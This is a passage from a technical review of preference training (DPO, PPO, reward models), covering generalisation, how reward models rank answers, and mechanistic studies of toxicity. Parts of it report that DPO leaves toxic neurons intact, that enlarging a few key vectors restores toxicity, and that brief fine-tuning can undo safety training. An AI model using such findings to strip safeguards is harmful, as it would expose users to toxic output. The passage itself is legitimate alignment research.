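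DPO and PPO were almost equal in factuality on familiar instructions, but DPO was 7 to 10 points ahead on unfamiliar ones. This is some of the better evidence that DPO can generalise at least as well as reinforcement learning. But DPO's answers were much longer than PPO's, which may account for some of the lead. Janiak and colleagues define factuality as both accuracy and completeness, and a longer answer has more room to be complete.

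On safety, DPO did better on one of the two new datasets and PPO did better on the other. SFT did poorly, but it is not a fair baseline here because only the DPO and PPO models had been trained on safety data.

The judge also agreed with human annotators more often on safety (98.4% of comparisons) than on factuality (77.6%) or conciseness (63.2%). DPO's safety transferred less well in a second model, Qwen2. After DPO, Qwen2 answered 7.3% of in-distribution harmful requests unsafely, but about 42% of those in each of the new datasets. The team did not run PPO on Qwen2, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning would have transferred better.

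### Giving DPO fresh answers

PPO differs from DPO in two ways at once, since it has both an explicit reward model and on-policy data. One way to study the second difference is to keep the DPO loss but replace the stored answers with new ones from the policy. Iterative DPO does this in rounds, and online DPO does it continually during training. Xu and colleagues used the following procedure for iterative DPO:

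1. The current policy writes new answers to the training prompts.
2. A reward model trained on the original preferences decides which answer is better.
3. DPO trains the policy on the new pairs.
4. The resulting policy becomes the reference model for the next round.

Fresh answers should help because they contain the mistakes that the policy makes now. If the rejected answer in a stored pair contains an error that the policy never makes, lowering that answer's probability may barely change what the policy writes. New pairs also let the reward model reject bad answers that DPO itself has made more likely.

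Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They trained Llama-2-7B and measured helpfulness relative to a model released by the dataset's creators:

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| The same, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT also on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
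| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| SFT on general instructions, then PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Iterative DPO matched PPO in safety after two rounds, though it remained much less helpful. The third row shows that a simpler method also helps, which is to do extra SFT on safe answers from the dataset before DPO. This brought the starting model closer to the preference data and raised the share of safe answers after DPO by 16 points, without any new sampling.

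Round 1 changed the labels as well as the answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to on-policy data alone. A reward model labelled the new pairs, and its labels may be more consistent than the originals. Cleaning the stored data worked better than one round of sampling. When Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe, ordinary DPO reached 95.8%, although its helpfulness fell to −2.86.

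On Anthropic's dialogue data, iterative DPO closed about three-fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO, as scored by a reward model not used in training. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO still beat iterative DPO by 36% to 28%. Training on fresh answers therefore seems to explain much of PPO's advantage in dialogue, but not all of it. Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, in which online training beat offline DPO, are consistent with this.

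Programming was different. Xu and colleagues had Code Llama write five programs for each problem and used test cases to label them, so the labels were almost perfect. The table shows the share of problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts:

| Difficulty | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Interview | 10.1% | 9.3% | 18.0% |
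| Competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO made the model slightly worse at every level. Bad labels can't be the cause, but the data was only partly on-policy. For many problems none of the model's five programs worked, and the team then used a correct program from the dataset as the chosen answer. So for the hardest problems, the training data paired the model's failures with solutions it might never have written. A smaller Code Llama model with 7 billion parameters gained nothing from PPO, so the benefit of reinforcement learning also depended on how good the model already was.

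Iterative DPO loses some of DPO's appeal because developers must generate answers and usually train a reward model. It still avoids PPO's value function, and developers can generate and label the answers before each round of training. All of these tests used prompts like those in training. They show that newly generated answers can correct a mismatch between the policy and its preference data, but not that a model trained this way does better in a new domain.

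### Training for a shift in preferences

Neither PPO nor iterative DPO addresses preference shift, because a reward model trained on old preferences still scores new answers according to those preferences.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* proposes to prepare for such shifts during training. Instead of minimising the average loss on the dataset, distributionally robust DPO minimises the worst average loss on any distribution close to it:

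minimise over policies: the largest average DPO loss over all distributions Q within distance ρ of the training data

The radius ρ sets how large a shift the policy should withstand. At ρ = 0, this is ordinary DPO.

Suppose that 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the permitted distributions include any in which up to 30% prefer B. Ordinary DPO has the lowest loss when it predicts a 90% preference for A. The worst permitted case for any policy that favours A is the one where 30% prefer B, so the robust version predicts a 70% preference for A. Their losses depend on what people turn out to prefer:

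| Share preferring B in use | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 2.08 | 1.12 |

The robust policy does worse if preferences stay the same and better if they move far enough towards B. But it still ranks A above B in every row, including the last, where nearly everyone prefers B. It is protected by being less confident, and has no information about what people's new preferences will be.

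With many pairs, preparing for the worst case means giving more weight to pairs with a high loss. If ρ limits the KL divergence from the training data, each pair's worst-case weight is proportional to exp(loss / τ), where a smaller τ corresponds to a larger permitted shift. Suppose that 90% of the pairs have a loss of 0.3 and the other 10%, from a minority of users, have a loss of 1.5. With τ at 1, the minority's share of the total weight rises from 10% to 27%.

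This helps if the minority's preferences will become more common. But pairs with wrong labels also tend to have a high loss, so the formula gives them more weight too. Developers cannot tell a neglected group from a labelling error by the loss alone, so they need other information about which shifts to expect.

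## Tests of how well a DPO model ranks unseen answers

A DPO model's implicit reward can score any answer. In comparisons, an explicit reward model trained on the same preference pairs usually ranks unseen answers better when they cover familiar subjects in new words. When the subject changes to mathematics or programming, the results conflict, and the DPO model sometimes does better.

### How the test works

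As in other ranking tests, a model ranks an unseen pair correctly if it scores the chosen answer higher. The explicit reward model's final layer computes its score from the hidden representation, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the prompt and answer together. The DPO model's score is its implicit reward.

Both models can start from the same network and minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss on the same pairs. If the training settings are also fair to both, any difference in accuracy comes from how each model turns the network's output into a score.

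### Ranking answers from other datasets

Lin and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison in 2024 with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on unseen pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others, including web-based question answering and Reddit summaries. The table averages their accuracies over the three models:

| Training pairs | In-distribution, implicit | In-distribution, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
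| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |

The explicit reward model did better than the implicit reward in 52% of in-distribution comparisons. On the other datasets it did better in more than 90%, but its lead averaged only 3 points and never exceeded 7. Both kinds of model lost far more when the dataset changed, about 13 points for implicit rewards and 10 for explicit ones, so choosing an explicit model would have avoided only about a fifth of the implicit reward's loss.

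A new dataset changes the prompts, the answers and the labellers at once. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested Gemma-2B separately on prompt shift and response shift, using the news summaries for the first and the new Llama-3 answers for the second, both described earlier. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

There were exceptions, such as Gemma-2B's results on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. When trained on Chatbot Arena, the model scored 73.6% with the implicit reward and 62.0% with the explicit one. When it was trained on UltraFeedback instead, the explicit reward did better, at 83.0% compared with 71.7% for the implicit one.

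### New wording and new subjects

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested changes of wording and changes of subject separately. They used 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs to train both kinds of reward model from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To change the wording, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the test answers using as few of the original words as possible, or translate them into French or Spanish. The meaning stayed the same, so the original labels should still hold. To change the subject, they used two sets of maths answers and one of code.

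| Test answers | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Maths (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust than explicit rewards to changes of wording, but do as well or better when the domain changes. Implicit rewards were less accurate on reworded and translated answers, which supports the first claim, but they were already less accurate on new answers in the original wording. The drops from the original wording do not support the claim, because rewording lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones, and translation lowered it more for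 the explicit models. Razin and colleagues explain the gap on the original wording by arguing that an ordinary test set is already a mild change of wording, because its answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words.

The in-distribution gap of more than 10 points is much larger than the one Lin and colleagues found with UltraFeedback, possibly because of the amount of data. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs for one or two passes, while Razin and colleagues made five passes through 2,000 pairs, until both kinds of model ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly. Training repeatedly on a small set probably makes it easier for a model to fit the labels by relying on particular words.

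The advantage of implicit rewards on new subjects (an average of 72.0%, against 62.1% for explicit rewards) is also less certain than it looks. Most of it comes from a single maths test on which the explicit models did little better than guessing. It also conflicts with Lin and colleagues' result for Gemma-2B, where the explicit model trained on UltraFeedback was 11 points ahead on RewardBench's reasoning questions. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards sometimes do better.

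They repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH. Both kinds of model then ranked about 97% of new RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's maths answers, which cover the same subject in different wording, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%. The implicit models had scored 73.7% after training on general chat, so they ranked these maths answers less accurately after training on maths than after training on chat. On chat answers, both kinds of model scored nearly the same, but below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. On code, the implicit models were again ahead, by 74.0% to 60.4%.

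### How the two scores change during training

Razin and colleagues explain the sensitivity to wording by working out how one training step changes the score of an answer that isn't in the training pair. They simplify the problem by holding the hidden representations fixed and training only the final layer.

Suppose that "yes" is the chosen answer to a prompt and "no" the rejected one, and that the test asks for a ranking of "sure" and "never". In an explicit reward model, the final layer is a single list of weights, and the score is its dot product with the answer's hidden representation h. The training step changes the score of a new answer by an amount proportional to

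h(new answer) · [ h("yes") − h("no") ]

If the network represents "yes" as (1, 0), "no" as (−1, 0), "sure" as (0.8, 0.6) and "never" as (−0.8, 0.6), this product is 1.6 for "sure" and −1.6 for "never". The model has learned to prefer "sure" to "never", even though neither word appeared in the preference data, because the network already represents words with similar meanings by similar numbers.

The final layer of a language model instead has separate weights for each token in the vocabulary. DPO on this pair changes the weights for "yes" and "no" but not those for "sure" and "never". The probabilities of "sure" and "never" still change, because all the probabilities must add up to 1, but they change by the same factor. Their implicit rewards therefore stay equal, however well the network represents the words.

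Razin and colleagues prove this for any training set of one-token answers that both kinds of model can fit. On answers that never occur in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at 50%, counting each tie as half correct. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs that would be ranked correctly by the linear classifier that separates the training answers' hidden representations by the widest margin. Im and Li's more favourable guarantee for DPO doesn't contradict this, because it covers new prompts whose answers use the same tokens as the training answers.

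With longer answers, an implicit reward can even move in the wrong direction. Its change is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new answer and one in the training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient:

coefficient = (1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0) − P(new token | training context) − P(training token | new context) + overlap

The overlap is each token's probability in one context times its probability in the other, summed over the whole vocabulary. Terms from the chosen answer count positively and those from the rejected answer negatively.

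Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45, "sure" 0.45 and "no" 0.10 in both contexts. The overlap is 0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10², or 0.415. If both tokens are "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.415 = 0.515. If the training token is "yes" and the new one is "sure", the coefficient is −0.485, because both words could fill the same position and making one more likely takes probability from the other. An answer that means the same as the chosen one can therefore lose reward if it uses different words.

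### A test with rewritten opinions

Razin and colleagues tested this prediction by training four small models on statements from Anthropic's personality tests. The chosen answers agreed with the statement, for example "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, for example "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly, even for new statements. The team then reworded the answers, for example to "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly.

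An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit reward was almost always higher for the wrong answer. The wording probably contributed, because both reworded agreeing answers begin with "My", and in the training data only rejected answers began that way. DPO would have made "My" less likely as an opening, which lowers the implicit reward of any answer that starts with it. This supports the claim that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens, but other paraphrases might have given a much less extreme result.

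The theory assumes that hidden representations stay fixed, but the predicted sensitivity to wording also appeared in experiments where every weight in the network was trained. Razin and colleagues also tested two other explanations with Llama-3.1-8B. An implicit reward depends on the hidden representations at every token, while an explicit reward model usually uses only the one at the last token, so they built an explicit model that averaged the representations across all tokens. They also removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and neither change altered the pattern.

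### Does learning to write make ranking harder?

Another possible explanation is that DPO ties ranking answers to writing them, since raising an answer's implicit reward also raises the probability that the model will write it. If writing correct answers is harder than recognising them, a DPO model might rank badly because it has to learn the harder skill too.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank answers perfectly even if it rarely generates a correct one. They multiply the reference model's probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(δ/β), and rescale. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the model ranks every such pair correctly. If β and δ are both 0.1, the factor is e, or about 2.7. A model that wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts would now do so less than three times in a billion.

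They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network of ten points, the chosen answer was a valid route and the rejected answer an invalid one. After training on 1,000 pairs, Pythia-1B ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly with the implicit reward and 98.0% with the explicit one. When the DPO model had to write a route itself, with one attempt per network, it never produced a valid one. (Guessing would almost never succeed either, since a random ordering of ten points traces any particular cycle about once in 181,000 attempts.)

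This single artificial task shows that a model can learn to rank answers without learning to write them, but it can't show that the double role never matters. Swamy and colleagues also rely on judging being easier than writing, but they use it to explain why policies trained online give better answers. Razin and colleagues accept that this explanation may be right, and reject it only as an explanation for poor ranking.

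### Tests from 2026

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for. Each test item has four answers in different styles and a prompt that suits only one of them. For example, a lawyer who needs a definition of armed robbery should get the short formal answer, and a safety workshop for teenagers should get the long casual one. The explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 project ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model with the same backbone. When choosing among all four answers, the explicit model picked the right one 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing.

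This result points in the same direction as the earlier studies, but it compares two finished models that share a base model and may have been trained on different pairs. The training data, as well as the form of the score, may therefore contribute to the difference. Language models also wrote all the prompts and answers.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, compared the two kinds of score on maths, with training pairs made of one correct and one incorrect solution from the model's own samples. In the first test, the reward model picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 new solutions from the same source, and the score is the average share of picks that were correct. The second asked it to locate wrong steps in solutions written in an unfamiliar format, and gave an F₁ score out of 100. The last column shows a modified implicit reward:

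| Base model | Picking, explicit | Picking, DPO | Wrong steps, explicit | Wrong steps, DPO | Wrong steps, modified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.1 | 26.3 | 38.2 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.3 | 46.7 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.3 | 7.7 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

The two scores were almost equally good at picking whole solutions, but for three of the four models, DPO's was worse at finding wrong steps. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the change of format. The task also differs from DPO training, which constrains only the total reward of a complete answer. If a two-step solution has a total reward of 1, the loss is the same whether the steps have rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 or of 3 and −2.

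The modified version keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every point in the solution to predict whether the final answer will be correct. It matched or beat the explicit model at finding wrong steps with all four base models. A log-ratio can therefore work well as a score under this shift, and at least part of DPO's weakness here comes from what its loss does not determine.

### Ranking by raw probability

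Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, reported much worse rankings, but they measured something else. They counted a pair as correct if the policy gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, without comparing either with the reference model. The two measures can disagree, as in this example of log-probabilities:

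| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen | −50 | −47 | +3 |
| Rejected | −44 | −46 | −2 |

The model ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward, since the chosen answer has gained probability and the rejected one has lost it. The rejected answer is still e times as likely as the chosen one, however, so the ranking by raw probability is wrong. Wills and colleagues' contextual preference accuracy also uses the change in probability. Evaluators sometimes mix the two measures. When no reference model is available, *Reward Auditor* (2025) treats the reference probability as 1 for every answer, which turns the implicit reward into a ranking by raw probability.

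Chen and colleagues tested four public models, two of them trained with DPO. The models gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in only 40% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Length explains some of this, because chosen answers tend to be longer and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Adjusting for length raised accuracy to 53% or 54%. A model that perfectly optimised the DPO or RLHF objective would have scored far higher, usually above 90%.

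The form of the DPO loss explains why training falls so far short. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability that is higher than the chosen answer's by c, the policy ranks the pair correctly by raw probability only once the loss is at or below −log σ(βc). In the example, c is 6 and β is 0.1, so the loss has to fall from 0.474 to 0.437. Long answers can easily differ by 50, which requires a loss below 0.007. By then the gradient weight is also below 0.007, so the pair has almost stopped influencing training.

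When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue pairs, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings by the time validation loss was lowest. Most of the drop in loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

They consider raw probability the more practical measure because the policy generates answers according to its probabilities, not its log-ratios. But a model will almost never generate either of two particular long answers, so their order matters less than how training changes the probabilities of similar answers. The paper's title is accurate only for rankings by raw probability. Rankings by implicit reward, which the DPO loss trains directly, are well above chance on new pairs from the same dataset.

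### From ranking to writing

A model can rank answers well and still write poor ones, as the Hamiltonian cycles show. A DPO model with a weaker implicit reward also won't necessarily write worse than a model trained with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues found that implicit rewards were worse at ranking news summaries, but in Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, Llama models trained only on Reddit data wrote news summaries about as well after DPO as after PPO or GRPO.

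Ranking affects writing more directly when the reward model supplies labels for further training. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO on Gemma-2B. Each new pair consisted of the best and worst of eight answers, as judged by either an explicit reward model or the first DPO model's implicit reward. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

| Labeller | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
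| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Both versions started from the same DPO policy, so the labeller accounts for the difference. Two rounds with the explicit model added 3.8 points, compared with 1.0 for two rounds with the implicit reward. This result comes from one small model, but Gao and colleagues found something similar with reinforcement learning. When they replaced DPO's implicit reward with their modified version as the extra training signal for GRPO, average maths accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.3 points in all four models. Better ranking doesn't always bring such gains. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the larger reward model was much better at picking answers but barely improved the policy.

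Chen and colleagues tracked raw-probability accuracy and win rate while training Pythia-2.8B with DPO. Both rose at first, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, the win rate fell while accuracy and the loss on test pairs kept improving. The researchers suggest that widening the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. A developer who used test loss or accuracy to decide when to stop training would have missed the point at which the model's answers were best.

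## Studies of what DPO changes inside the model

Test scores can't show why a DPO model does better on new material, so some researchers have looked inside the network, mainly by studying how DPO makes models less toxic. In that work, training on English pairs alone also made models less toxic in other languages, apparently because the languages share neurons. Other researchers have tracked the probabilities of answers during training and found that DPO often makes the chosen answers less likely, and that the lost probability sometimes goes to harmful answers.

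### Toxic neurons that remain after training

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to this list. Much of the addition comes from the layer's neurons:

addition = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Neuron i has a key vector and a value vector vᵢ, both the same for every text. Its activation mᵢ varies with the text and is large when the residual stream points in a similar direction to the key vector. Adding a value vector to the stream makes certain tokens more likely, and for some neurons these tokens are insults or obscenities.

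Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for neurons linked to toxic text in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's residual stream, then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the direction the classifier had learned. One of these vectors promotes words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

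They then trained GPT-2 with DPO. Each prompt was a sentence from Wikipedia, the chosen answer was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected answer was a toxic continuation they produced by steering GPT-2 with the classifier. The table gives average scores from an automated toxicity detector on 1,199 prompts meant to provoke toxic text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

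| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| After DPO, with seven key vectors enlarged | 0.458 | 23.30 |

Lee and colleagues found that DPO halved toxicity but hardly changed the toxic value vectors. After training, weights throughout the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream away from the key vectors that activate the toxic neurons. The researchers describe this as bypassing the toxic neurons without removing them.

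The last row of the table shows a test of this account. If the toxic neurons still work but no longer activate, making them easier to activate should restore the toxicity. Multiplying just seven toxic key vectors by ten restored it, without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO makes small changes across many weights because of the KL constraint. They did not compare DPO with training that lacks this constraint, and the low learning rates typical of DPO could have a similar effect.

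### From English pairs to other languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used the same 24,576 English pairs to train six models. They tested each one on about 1,000 prompts in 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian and Indonesian. For every prompt, the model wrote 25 short continuations. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages:

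| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four larger models improved less. Li and colleagues think this is because they trained all the weights of the two small models, but in the larger ones trained only add-on modules with under 2% of the weights. Continuations became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 18.7 to 23.7 for mGPT. The larger BLOOM model's scores on knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages barely changed.

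To explain the transfer, they repeated the search for toxic neurons in mGPT, using English prompts and a classifier trained on English comments. Of the 100 value vectors closest to the toxic direction, 36 belonged to neurons that were active on the toxic prompts. Many of these vectors promote words for one theme in several languages. One promotes words for sex in English, Spanish, Russian and Italian.

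The key vectors also work across languages. Before DPO, toxic prompts in many languages activated the same 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons, and after DPO the activations were lower in all of those languages. When Li and colleagues lowered the activations directly, without DPO, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032.

If shared neurons explain the transfer, it should be strongest for languages that the model represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by testing how well mGPT's internal representations could match 200 prompts to their English translations. Matching accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity. Toxicity fell most in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. The last four also had the least training text in mGPT, so transfer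 may be weakest for languages with little training data, which need it most.

This is unusually good evidence of DPO generalising under a large prompt shift, because the result held for six models and Li and colleagues directly tested a mechanism for it. But they had no matched SFT or reinforcement learning baseline, so the experiment doesn't show that DPO transfers better than other methods. The result may also depend on the task. They cite earlier work in which training models to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly between languages, even to widely used ones such as Chinese. Continuing a text without insults may depend more on features that languages share than recognising a dangerous request does.

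### Small changes across the whole network

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. They used activation patching, running the original model with selected neurons set to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly through the toxic neurons, patching them would reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does.

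| Model | Original | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The earlier account was based on GPT-2, and it fits that model better than Llama or Gemma. Patching the 256 most toxic neurons produced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, but only about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

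The fourth column covers many more neurons, which Yang and colleagues sorted into four groups by whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away from it. Patching all four groups came close to DPO's effect in two models and exceeded it in the other two.

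This explains less than it may seem to, because the four groups contain every neuron whose contribution moved away from toxicity, which is 52% to 58% of the network. Patching left out the remaining neurons, whose contributions moved towards toxicity, and this is probably why it sometimes did better than DPO. The experiment does show that the effect is the net result of small changes almost everywhere in the network. Yang and colleagues also changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in the directions their account predicts. With no training, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though it somewhat worsened a measure of text quality.

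The cross-language result still holds, but its explanation needs a qualification. Li and colleagues lowered 36 activations by hand, which shows that those neurons can cause toxic text in many languages. But they chose the size of the reduction themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that DPO works mainly through those neurons. Yang and colleagues tested only English prompts, so it is unclear whether the thousands of smaller changes also carry over between languages.

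### How durable the change is

Both accounts imply that a behaviour learned through DPO can generalise widely and still be easy to undo. The toxic value vectors remain intact after training, and anyone who can edit the weights can reactivate them. Lee and colleagues also cite studies in which further fine-tuning undid safety training, sometimes with as few as 100 examples. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "thinly masked" and suggest that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could expose them, but they did not test this.

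This weakness may not be specific to DPO. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that other kinds of fine-tuning also leave most pretrained abilities in place, and neither team compared DPO with SFT or PPO. The two teams' results are a reason not to treat a low toxicity score as proof that a model can no longer write toxic text, however it was trained.

### Chosen answers that become less likely

The DPO loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-ratio to −8 for the chosen answer and −16 for the rejected one. The implicit rewards are then −0.8 and −1.6, so the margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.371, down from 0.693 at the start of training. But the chosen answer is now about 3,000 times less likely than under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about 9 million times less likely.

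Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Some displacement is to be expected, because developers often run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, and those answers then resemble samples from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the average log-ratio over such samples is minus a KL divergence. The average therefore starts at zero, and any change to the policy, good or bad, makes it negative. For example, if the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and their average is −0.22.

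In some of Razin and colleagues' experiments, chosen answers became more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a version of the argument above that concludes that DPO inevitably makes them less likely, but this is too strong because chosen answers are never exactly a sample from the reference model.

### Where the lost probability goes

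Razin and colleagues began with the simplest possible case. They trained models on a single statement from Anthropic's personality tests, with one-token answers. A short round of SFT first made the chosen token likely. The table gives the largest fall in its probability during DPO, averaged over ten statements:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained most |
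| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

The displacement was harmless when the two answers had opposite meanings, but when they had similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to say "Yes".

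The explanation lies in the final layer, where a token's logit is the dot product of its own list of weights with the hidden representation of the prompt. A DPO step moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's. Suppose that "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −0.5). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1). The first number, which separates negative answers from positive ones, has cancelled out. Moving the hidden representation in this direction changes the logits in proportion to these dot products:

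- "No": 0
- "Never": −1
- "Yes": 0.5

"Yes" gains the most, even though it was not in the training pair. This simplified version leaves out DPO's changes to the tokens' own lists, which Razin and colleagues include in their full analysis.

For longer answers, similarity between the hidden representations matters too. If H_c is the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected answer, their similarity score is

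H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

If H_c is (2, 0), a similar rejected answer with H_r = (2, 1) gives a score of 0, while a very different one with H_r = (−1, 2) gives −6. The theory predicts that pairs with higher scores cause more displacement.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores varying between groups. The higher a group's scores, the further the chosen answers' log-probabilities fell, though they rose in the groups with low scores. Superficial similarity, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

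### When training a model to refuse makes it comply

Displacement can do serious damage in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model generated two answers to every request, and a refusal ranked above an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model ranked them.

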